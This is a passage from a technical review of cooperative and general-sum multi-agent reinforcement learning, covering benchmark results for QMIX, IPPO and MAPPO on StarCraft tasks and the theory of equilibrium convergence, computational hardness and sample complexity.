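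Weighted QMIX reduces the problem by giving less weight to errors on joint actions that are unlikely to be the best. But Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, construct a game in which the agents fail to settle on the best joint action no matter how strong the weighting is. They also show that QPLEX, a later method that can represent any joint value, may stay with a poor joint action if training starts there. In each round of their method, only improvements over the previous choice count, which makes that choice and anything worse equally unattractive. They describe SMAC as nearly monotonic, which helps explain why QMIX did well there despite its limits.

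### Independent learners catch up

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) reported that an independent learner had beaten QMIX in three of the hardest battles, although the 2019 results had seemed to show that cooperative agents need a joint value. The learner, independent PPO (IPPO), uses proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method, and gives each agent's policy and critic only that agent's own observations.

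PPO trains on recent experience and has no replay buffer, so it avoids the problem that fingerprints address. It also limits how far a policy can move in one update. Training maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A )

where ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, A is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected, and "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If a successful action had a probability of 0.5, for example, raising it above 0.6 brings no further gain in that update.

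Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found this limit essential. Without any clipping, IPPO did poorly in all six battles they tested, and a lower learning rate didn't make up for it. They suggest that clipping reduces some forms of non-stationarity, which is plausible because teammates that change slowly are easier to learn with. However, the experiments didn't measure non-stationarity directly.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compares IPPO with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), whose critic also receives information about the whole battle during training. The comparison used 23 battles and six training runs for each method. The table gives median win rates in per cent, next to QMIX's scores from 2019.

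| Battle | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, 2021 | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 70 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 69 | 87.5 | 86.7 | 90.6 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 49 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 93.8 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 3 | 9.4 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 1 | 84.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 |

IPPO matched or beat QMIX in 21 of the 23 battles, and MAPPO did so in all of them, although some of the differences were smaller than the spread between runs. QMIX also scored far higher in some battles than it had in 2019. Yu and colleagues tuned it as thoroughly as their own methods and trained for up to 10 million steps, so some of its low scores in 2019 were probably due more to the settings and training time than to the method.

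Implementation also affected the comparison between IPPO and MAPPO. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cited a win rate of 0 for an early version of MAPPO against 24 zerglings, where the later version won every time. Yu and colleagues found little difference between the two methods in most battles. MAPPO's central critic made more difference in the battle with 27 marines and in five-player Hanabi, where MAPPO averaged 23.0 points and IPPO 20.8.

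### Battles that agents could memorise

High win rates in SMAC are weaker evidence of coordination than they seemed, because the same units start in the same places every time and a team can often win by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained agents that received only their own ID number and the current time step, so they couldn't see teammates or enemies. These agents did as well as those with normal observations in several battles, and failed to learn a good policy in only four.

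SMACv2 randomises unit types and starting positions, and gives different units different ranges. Agents that received no observations could no longer learn a good policy in any battle. QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO won roughly half their battles against equal numbers, but very few when 20 agents faced 23 enemies. This time QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, although the gap was often small and MAPPO was still improving in several battles when training stopped. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically.

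Ellis and colleagues also designed a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it. The others have to infer the enemy's position from their teammates' behaviour. QMIX and MAPPO both performed poorly on this version, though in some cases they came close to winning consistently when every agent could see the enemies in its range.

### The methods in 2025 and 2026

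IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX remained standard baselines, but newer methods had overtaken them on some tasks. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), IPPO and MAPPO were competitive in most of the original battles, but a new way of crediting agents for their contributions clearly beat them on SMACv2. In *TABX* (2026), a newer battle simulator, both PPO methods did well in most scenarios. IPPO beat MAPPO in three, and QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several. *MASTARS* (2026) still used both StarCraft benchmarks to test agents that learn from recorded battles.

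These successes depend heavily on the reward. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) reports that IPPO never won a battle of three marines against three when agents were rewarded only for winning. With the usual reward for damage and kills, Yu and colleagues' IPPO had a median win rate of 100 per cent in that battle.

The results also may not carry over to other tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many algorithms with leading results on SMAC and a football game could do worse than standard methods on other cooperative tasks. Agents can even overfit to SMAC's scripted enemy. *MARPO* (2025) explains that the SMAC-Hard variant therefore switches at random between several scripted opponents.

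*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined IPPO and MAPPO agents in 37 scenarios, including battles from both StarCraft benchmarks. Memory improved performance in only 43 per cent of the scenarios, although these tasks are meant to require agents to infer what they can't see. Agents commonly coordinated, but often by matching their actions at the same moment, with little sign that they were responding to their partners' earlier actions.

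SMACv2 does better than the original in this respect. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) confirmed that SMACv2 battles require memory, but found that actions depended much less on current observations than in Hanabi (22 per cent of the theoretical maximum, compared with 69 per cent). Actions depended on past observations to about the same degree in both.

### What a solver would add

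When agents share a reward, an equilibrium solver might return the best joint action or a worse equilibrium. In the penalty game, both agents playing B is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to A alone lowers the reward from 0 to −12. Using a solver therefore adds the problem of choosing between equilibria, which a central learner avoids by maximising the joint value directly.

Agents can still reach a bad equilibrium without a solver, since QMIX and independent learners can both end up with a payoff of 0 in games of this kind. But training together settles the choice for the whole team, and each agent can then act on it without communicating. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that in battle, a difficult simultaneous choice can become a series of easier ones. For example, if one marine wounds an enemy, the others can see this and join the attack at the next step.

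The case for a solver is stronger when agents' interests conflict. Rashid and colleagues assume in their QMIX paper that the environment is not adversarial, so a team has a best policy without randomness. That assumption fails in games such as rock-paper-scissors. When interests conflict only partly, a designer could still train agents to maximise their total reward, but an agent might then gain by deviating, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

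SMAC avoids such conflicts by using a scripted enemy. If the enemy also learned, each battle would become a zero-sum game between two teams, and a team with a predictable plan could lose to one that learned to counter it. An equilibrium solver might then help choose between whole-team strategies, while a method such as QMIX coordinated the units within each team.

Playing with unfamiliar partners is another difficulty, which the benchmark doesn't test because teammates always train together. Tessera and colleagues point out that agents trained together tend to develop arbitrary conventions that fail with new partners. Using the same solver doesn't guarantee that separately trained agents will play well together, as the two DORA runs showed in Diplomacy.

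## What theory says about convergence and cost

An equilibrium solver is most justified when agents' interests conflict, but the mathematical guarantees are much stronger for two-player zero-sum games than for general-sum ones. In general-sum games, the updates may never converge, and even correct Q-values may not determine an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium can also require too much computation or training experience.

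### Why zero-sum updates converge

The guarantee for zero-sum games rests on a short argument. Suppose two payoff matrices for player 1 differ by at most d in every cell, and their equilibrium values are v and w. Player 1 has a strategy that earns at least v on average in the first matrix, whatever player 2 does. If player 1 uses the same strategy in the second matrix, its average payoff against any reply changes by at most d, because an average of changes no larger than d is no larger than d. It therefore earns at least v − d, so w ≥ v − d. Swapping the matrices gives v ≥ w − d, and together

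|v − w| ≤ d

If two Q-functions differ by at most d anywhere, their training targets differ by at most γd, because the target discounts the next state's value by γ and averaging over possible next states cannot increase the difference. The update leaves the true Q-function unchanged, so each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 falls below 1 after 22 rounds. When agents learn from sampled transitions, the falling learning rate averages out the noise.

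The same argument works for common-payoff games, where the maximum takes the place of the equilibrium value. It fails in general-sum games because an agent's equilibrium payoff there depends on the other agents keeping to their own strategies, and a tiny change in the game's payoffs can give them a reason to deviate.

### Small errors and large jumps

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, e is a small number that may be positive or negative.

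| Payoffs to agents 1 and 2 | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 1 + e |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1 + e, −1 | 0, 0 |

At e = −0.01, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0.99 instead of 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium worth 1. At e = 0.01, defecting is better whatever the other agent does, and the only equilibrium is worth 0. If a solver selects the better equilibrium, the value it returns changes by 1 when the payoffs change by 0.02. That is 50 times the change in payoffs, compared with twice the change in the counterexample to Hu and Wellman's first proof. The ratio has no upper limit, because an arbitrarily small change in e can cross zero.

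A designer could avoid this particular jump by always selecting mutual defection, which is an equilibrium in both cases, but would give up the benefits of cooperation. Even this rule fails if a lone cooperator receives −e instead of −1. Cooperating is then always better at e = −0.01, and defecting is always better at e = 0.01. Each game has only one equilibrium, so no selection rule can prevent the value from dropping from 1 to 0.

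Neural networks routinely make small payoff errors, which can cause a jump in the selected equilibrium values. Adalat and colleagues rule this out by assuming that small errors cause only small changes in those values. To prove that a Nash update contracts, *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) likewise assumes that the selected equilibria are globally optimal, which is similar to one of Hu and Wellman's original conditions.

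Ties can cause a similar problem. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, two firms choose whole-number quantities from 0 to 9, the price is 10 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1 to produce. The pure equilibria are (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2). The survey's version of Nash Q-learning selects the equilibrium with the highest total profit, which the survey gives as (3, 3). But total profit is 18 in all three, so small estimation errors can determine whether a firm earns 6, 9 or 12. This probably explains why profits varied much more across 20 runs under Nash Q-learning (8.8 ± 1.3) than under independent Q-learning (9.1 ± 0.0).

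### Two games with the same Q-values

Even if learning converges to the exact Q-values of an equilibrium in a general-sum game, those values may not contain enough information to work out what the agents should do. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) proves this with a very simple kind of game.

Both games have two players and two states. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only player 2 has a choice in state 2. The choice is whether to stay in the current state or move to the other one. The discount factor is 0.75. The first column below gives the rewards in Zinkevich and colleagues' example game, and the second gives those in a companion game with slightly different rewards. Each cell lists player 1's reward, then player 2's.

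| Action | Rewards, first game | Rewards, second game | Equilibrium Q-values, both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| Player 2 sends | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

Neither game has a stationary equilibrium without randomness (a stationary policy always follows the same rule in the same state). If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, so player 2 prefers to keep, and player 1 prefers to send again. Each game has exactly one stationary equilibrium with randomness. In the first, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. In the second, both send with probability 1/2.

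The two equilibria have identical Q-values, so a solver given only those values cannot distinguish them. Player 1's actions are both worth 4 to it, and any mixture of them is an equilibrium of the stage game. Player 1 is indifferent at that moment, but player 2 gets 4 or 6 depending on which action player 1 takes. With the wrong mixture, player 2 is no longer indifferent between its own actions, and the strategies are no longer an equilibrium of the whole game. Playing stage-game equilibria gives an equilibrium of the whole game only if they are the same equilibria that produced the Q-values.

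Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has such a companion. They also show that updates using the equilibrium with the highest total payoff never converge to the stationary equilibrium's values in any of these games. In their example game, no rule for selecting an equilibrium makes the updates converge to those values when they start from zero.

The missing information is fairly easy to store. State 2 is worth 5.33 to player 1 in the first game and 5 in the second, and we can work out from this value how often player 2 sends. Zinkevich and colleagues mention storing state values alongside Q-values as a possible remedy, but they pursue a different one. Updates that don't converge often cycle, and the agents can play the corresponding policies in order. If no agent can gain by deviating at any point, the sequence is a cyclic equilibrium.

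In randomly generated games where players took turns, 48 per cent of the failures to find a stationary equilibrium occurred in games that had no deterministic one. In the rest, the updates missed an equilibrium that existed. But they settled on a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99 per cent of all the turn-taking games. When players moved simultaneously, with ten states and three actions each, every selection rule failed to find a stationary equilibrium in 26 per cent of games, but the updates still settled on a cycle in about 99 per cent. Convergence failures are fairly common in general-sum games, and allowing policies to change over time removes most of them.

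### What is hard to compute

Several papers on Nash Q-learning describe equilibrium computation as NP-hard, but this applies to only some of the tasks that a solver might perform.

| Task, given the full payoff table | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best joint action when agents share a reward | One pass through the table |
| All pure equilibria | Fast in the size of the table |
| An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game | Fast, by linear programming |
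| Any equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game | PPAD-complete |
| The equilibrium with the largest payoff sum | NP-hard |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. NP problems usually concern whether a solution exists, but Nash's theorem already guarantees that an equilibrium does. Finding one therefore belongs to a different class, PPAD, which covers problems where following a path must eventually lead to a solution. The Lemke-Howson algorithm follows such a path, which can be exponentially long. PPAD-complete problems are among the hardest in this class, and no fast algorithm is known for any of them.

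Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that the problem becomes NP-hard if the solver must find an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff, such as 10, which may not exist. Casgrain and colleagues describe Nash computation as NP-hard, which is therefore correct for choosing the best equilibrium, but not if any equilibrium will do. Adams and colleagues' largest-sum rule is easy to apply to pure equilibria, and becomes NP-hard only if the solver must also consider randomised ones.

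These results describe how the worst case grows with the size of the game. A solver can still handle a 6 × 6 matrix in milliseconds, so they can't explain failures in small games. With many agents, even the easy tasks become infeasible, because the table grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

One way to avoid the hard cases is to accept a weaker kind of equilibrium, such as the correlated equilibrium of correlated Q-learning, where no agent can gain by disobeying the mediator after hearing its recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), an agent must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing anything, and its only alternative is to ignore the recommendations altogether. For every agent i and every fixed action bᵢ, a CCE satisfies

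Σ π(a) [ Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0

with the sum over all joint actions a. Every correlated equilibrium is also a CCE, and in a single game linear programming finds either kind quickly.

The difference between the two matters because a CCE can include actions that are always worse than another available action. Suppose that in the left-right game an agent can also go left slowly, which lowers its payoff by 1 and changes nothing else. The mediator tells both agents to go left slowly half the time and to go right the other half. Each earns 9.5 on average. An agent that ignores the mediator and always goes to the same side matches its partner only half the time and earns at most 5, so this is a CCE. But an agent told to go left slowly would gain 1 by going at normal speed, so it is not a correlated equilibrium.

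Both kinds also need a shared random signal, as correlated Q-learning does. In the original left-right game, each agent gets 10 if a mediator picks a side at random and tells them both, compared with 5 on average if they toss separate coins.

### Why stationary policies are harder

Coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) are weaker than Nash equilibria and easy to compute in a single game, but not always in a Markov game. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) that finding even an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-hard, even with only two players who take turns and a fixed discount factor and error tolerance. When players take turns, only one acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, and a CCE is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium.

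If the policy may also depend on the number of steps played, the problem becomes easy. The designer can solve the last step first, use its values to solve the step before, and so on back to the start. Each state and step requires only a linear program to find a CCE. A discounted game has no last step, but rewards far in the future hardly count, so the calculation can stop after about log(1/ε) / (1 − γ) steps for a tolerance of ε, or about 92 steps when γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01. Working backward also avoids the convergence problem because it solves each stage game only once.

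Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that computing a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) remains PPAD-complete when one player controls every transition and both players affect the rewards, even if each player has only two actions. Turn-taking is therefore not the source of the difficulty. In the games they construct, a CCE need not reduce to a Nash equilibrium. Their result for a fixed tolerance is unconditional if the equilibrium must hold from every starting state. If it only has to hold on average over starting states, the result depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, as did the corresponding result of Daskalakis and colleagues.

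The 2026 paper also identifies an easier option for games where one player controls the transitions. Agents can efficiently learn a CCE if they draw one shared random number at the start and let it influence their behaviour throughout, but each recommendation no longer depends only on the current state.

A DQN that receives only the state represents a stationary policy, which is the hard case. Adding the step number to the input is a small change that lets the policy vary over time. The trading agents of Casgrain and colleagues already received the time as part of the state.

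### The cost of learning from experience

Agents that don't know the game need data as well as computation. To fill in a table of joint-action values, they must try every joint action in every state whose values they may need.

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this dependence on joint actions. The table gives the number of episodes needed to get within ε of each goal, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, Aᵢ the number of actions of agent i, and A the largest Aᵢ.

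| Method | Goal | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method that learns a model of the game | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | H⁴ S² A₁A₂…A_N / ε² |
| V-learning | Coarse correlated | H⁵ S A / ε² |
| V-learning | Correlated | H⁵ S A² / ε² |

With ten agents and five actions each, V-learning reduces the factor for actions in the sample bound from 9,765,625 to 5 for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) or 25 for a correlated equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, it also finds a Nash equilibrium with the same sample bound as for a CCE.

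Each agent runs V-learning separately and stores a value for each state and step, with no values for joint actions. It needs to see only the state, its own action and its own reward. At each visit it does three things:

1. It draws an action from its current policy for that state and step.
2. It moves the state's value towards the reward plus the next state's value, with a bonus that encourages exploration.
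3. It passes the result to a bandit algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities of its actions.

The bandit algorithm handles non-stationarity because its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the payoffs, so it also holds when they change because other agents are learning. The guarantee is that, in the long run, an agent could not have done much better by choosing one fixed action throughout. When this is true of every agent, their average joint behaviour is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Reaching a correlated equilibrium requires the stricter guarantee that an agent also could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* warns that researchers often credit this kind of self-play with reaching correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse ones.

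The result is less convenient to use than an ordinary policy. At the start of an episode, all the agents receive the same random seed, which selects a moment in training. At each step, they use the seed to pick an earlier visit to the current state and play the policies they were following then. Their actions therefore depend on the earlier picks as well as the state, and each agent has to store all its policies from training. For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues give a variant that produces ordinary policies. Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm learns a CCE whose recommendations depend only on the state and the step, and the number of samples it needs grows linearly with the number of agents.

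There is little room to reduce the dependence on actions further. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) points out that a two-agent game in which one agent has only a single action is an ordinary single-agent problem, which is known to need at least about H³SA / ε² episodes.

V-learning offers no comparable guarantee for Nash equilibria in general-sum games. According to *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), uncoupled learning, in which agents adapt without using each other's payoffs, cannot guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in general. In Nash Q-learning, every agent observes everyone's rewards, so it is not uncoupled, but it has to compute a Nash equilibrium at each update, which is computationally hard.

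None of these formulas predicts actual training times. Adams and colleagues' Sync task has two agents with five actions each, 625 possible arrangements of the agents, and episodes of up to 100 steps. If rewards per step lie between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 5 per cent of the largest possible return, V-learning's formula gives more than a trillion episodes, but the central controller learned the task in 350,000 steps. The formulas cover the worst possible game and are mainly useful for showing which requirements grow with the number of agents.

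### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network adds a fitting error to every round of updates. In a zero-sum game, contraction limits how much these errors accumulate. If each round shrinks the old error by a factor of γ and adds at most δ, the total settles at no more than δ / (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. Errors in the values then lead to a worse policy, and Fan and colleagues' bound for Minimax-DQN multiplies the fitting error by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The error is therefore still bounded in theory, but the guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. The simple argument also concerns the largest error, while training reduces the average error, so the guarantee requires good data coverage.

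No such bound holds for general-sum games, where a small fitting error can cause a jump of any relative size. Researchers can still check a result after training. Zinkevich and colleagues show that if the values change by at most ε in the last full round of updates, no agent can gain more than εγ / (1 − γ) by deviating from the resulting policy. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.95, the limit is 0.19. Their check requires knowing the game's rules, but a related idea can be used to train networks.

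Pérolat, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data*, start from the fact that Q-values alone are not enough. Their method learns each player's strategy πᵢ alongside its values vᵢ, and measures two errors, known as Bellman residuals:

- the difference between vᵢ(s) and the expected rᵢ + γvᵢ(s′) when everyone follows the current strategies; and
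- the same difference when player i instead takes its best action and the others keep to their strategies.

If the first residual is small in every state, vᵢ is close to what player i earns. If the second is small too, vᵢ is also close to the most player i could earn by deviating. The two amounts are then close to each other, so player i has little to gain by deviating. If neither residual exceeds 0.05 in any state and γ = 0.9, the gain is at most (0.05 + 0.05) / (1 − 0.9) = 1. Pérolat and colleagues prove a version for average residuals, which a network can realistically reduce, but it guarantees only that the average gain is small, so a player might still gain a lot in a rarely visited state.

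Their NashNetwork gives each player one network for Q-values and another for its strategy, and trains both to reduce the residuals on recorded data. It never calls an equilibrium solver, and only the strategy networks remain after training. On randomly generated games with 100 states, five actions and up to five players, switching to a best response would raise a player's return by no more than 8 per cent on average. This result is more trustworthy than most for general-sum methods because the researchers knew the rules of the games and could calculate the best responses exactly, instead of training an opponent to estimate them.

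However, the games suited the method in two ways. Players took turns, so the number of actions grew only linearly with the number of players. The results are therefore little evidence that the method scales to many players when they move simultaneously. Transitions were also deterministic, which avoids a bias in the residuals. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, the reward is 0 and γ = 0.9. The correct value is 4.5, but the target is always 0 or 9, so the squared residual is 20.25 even when every value is right. Training can reduce it by moving the two next-state values closer together, which makes them wrong. Drawing two independent next states for each action would remove the bias, but recorded data usually contain only one. Pérolat and colleagues report less conclusive results when transitions were random.

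Reducing the residuals is also a non-convex problem, so training can stop while they are still large. Even if training succeeds, it finds only one equilibrium, and the designer cannot control which one.
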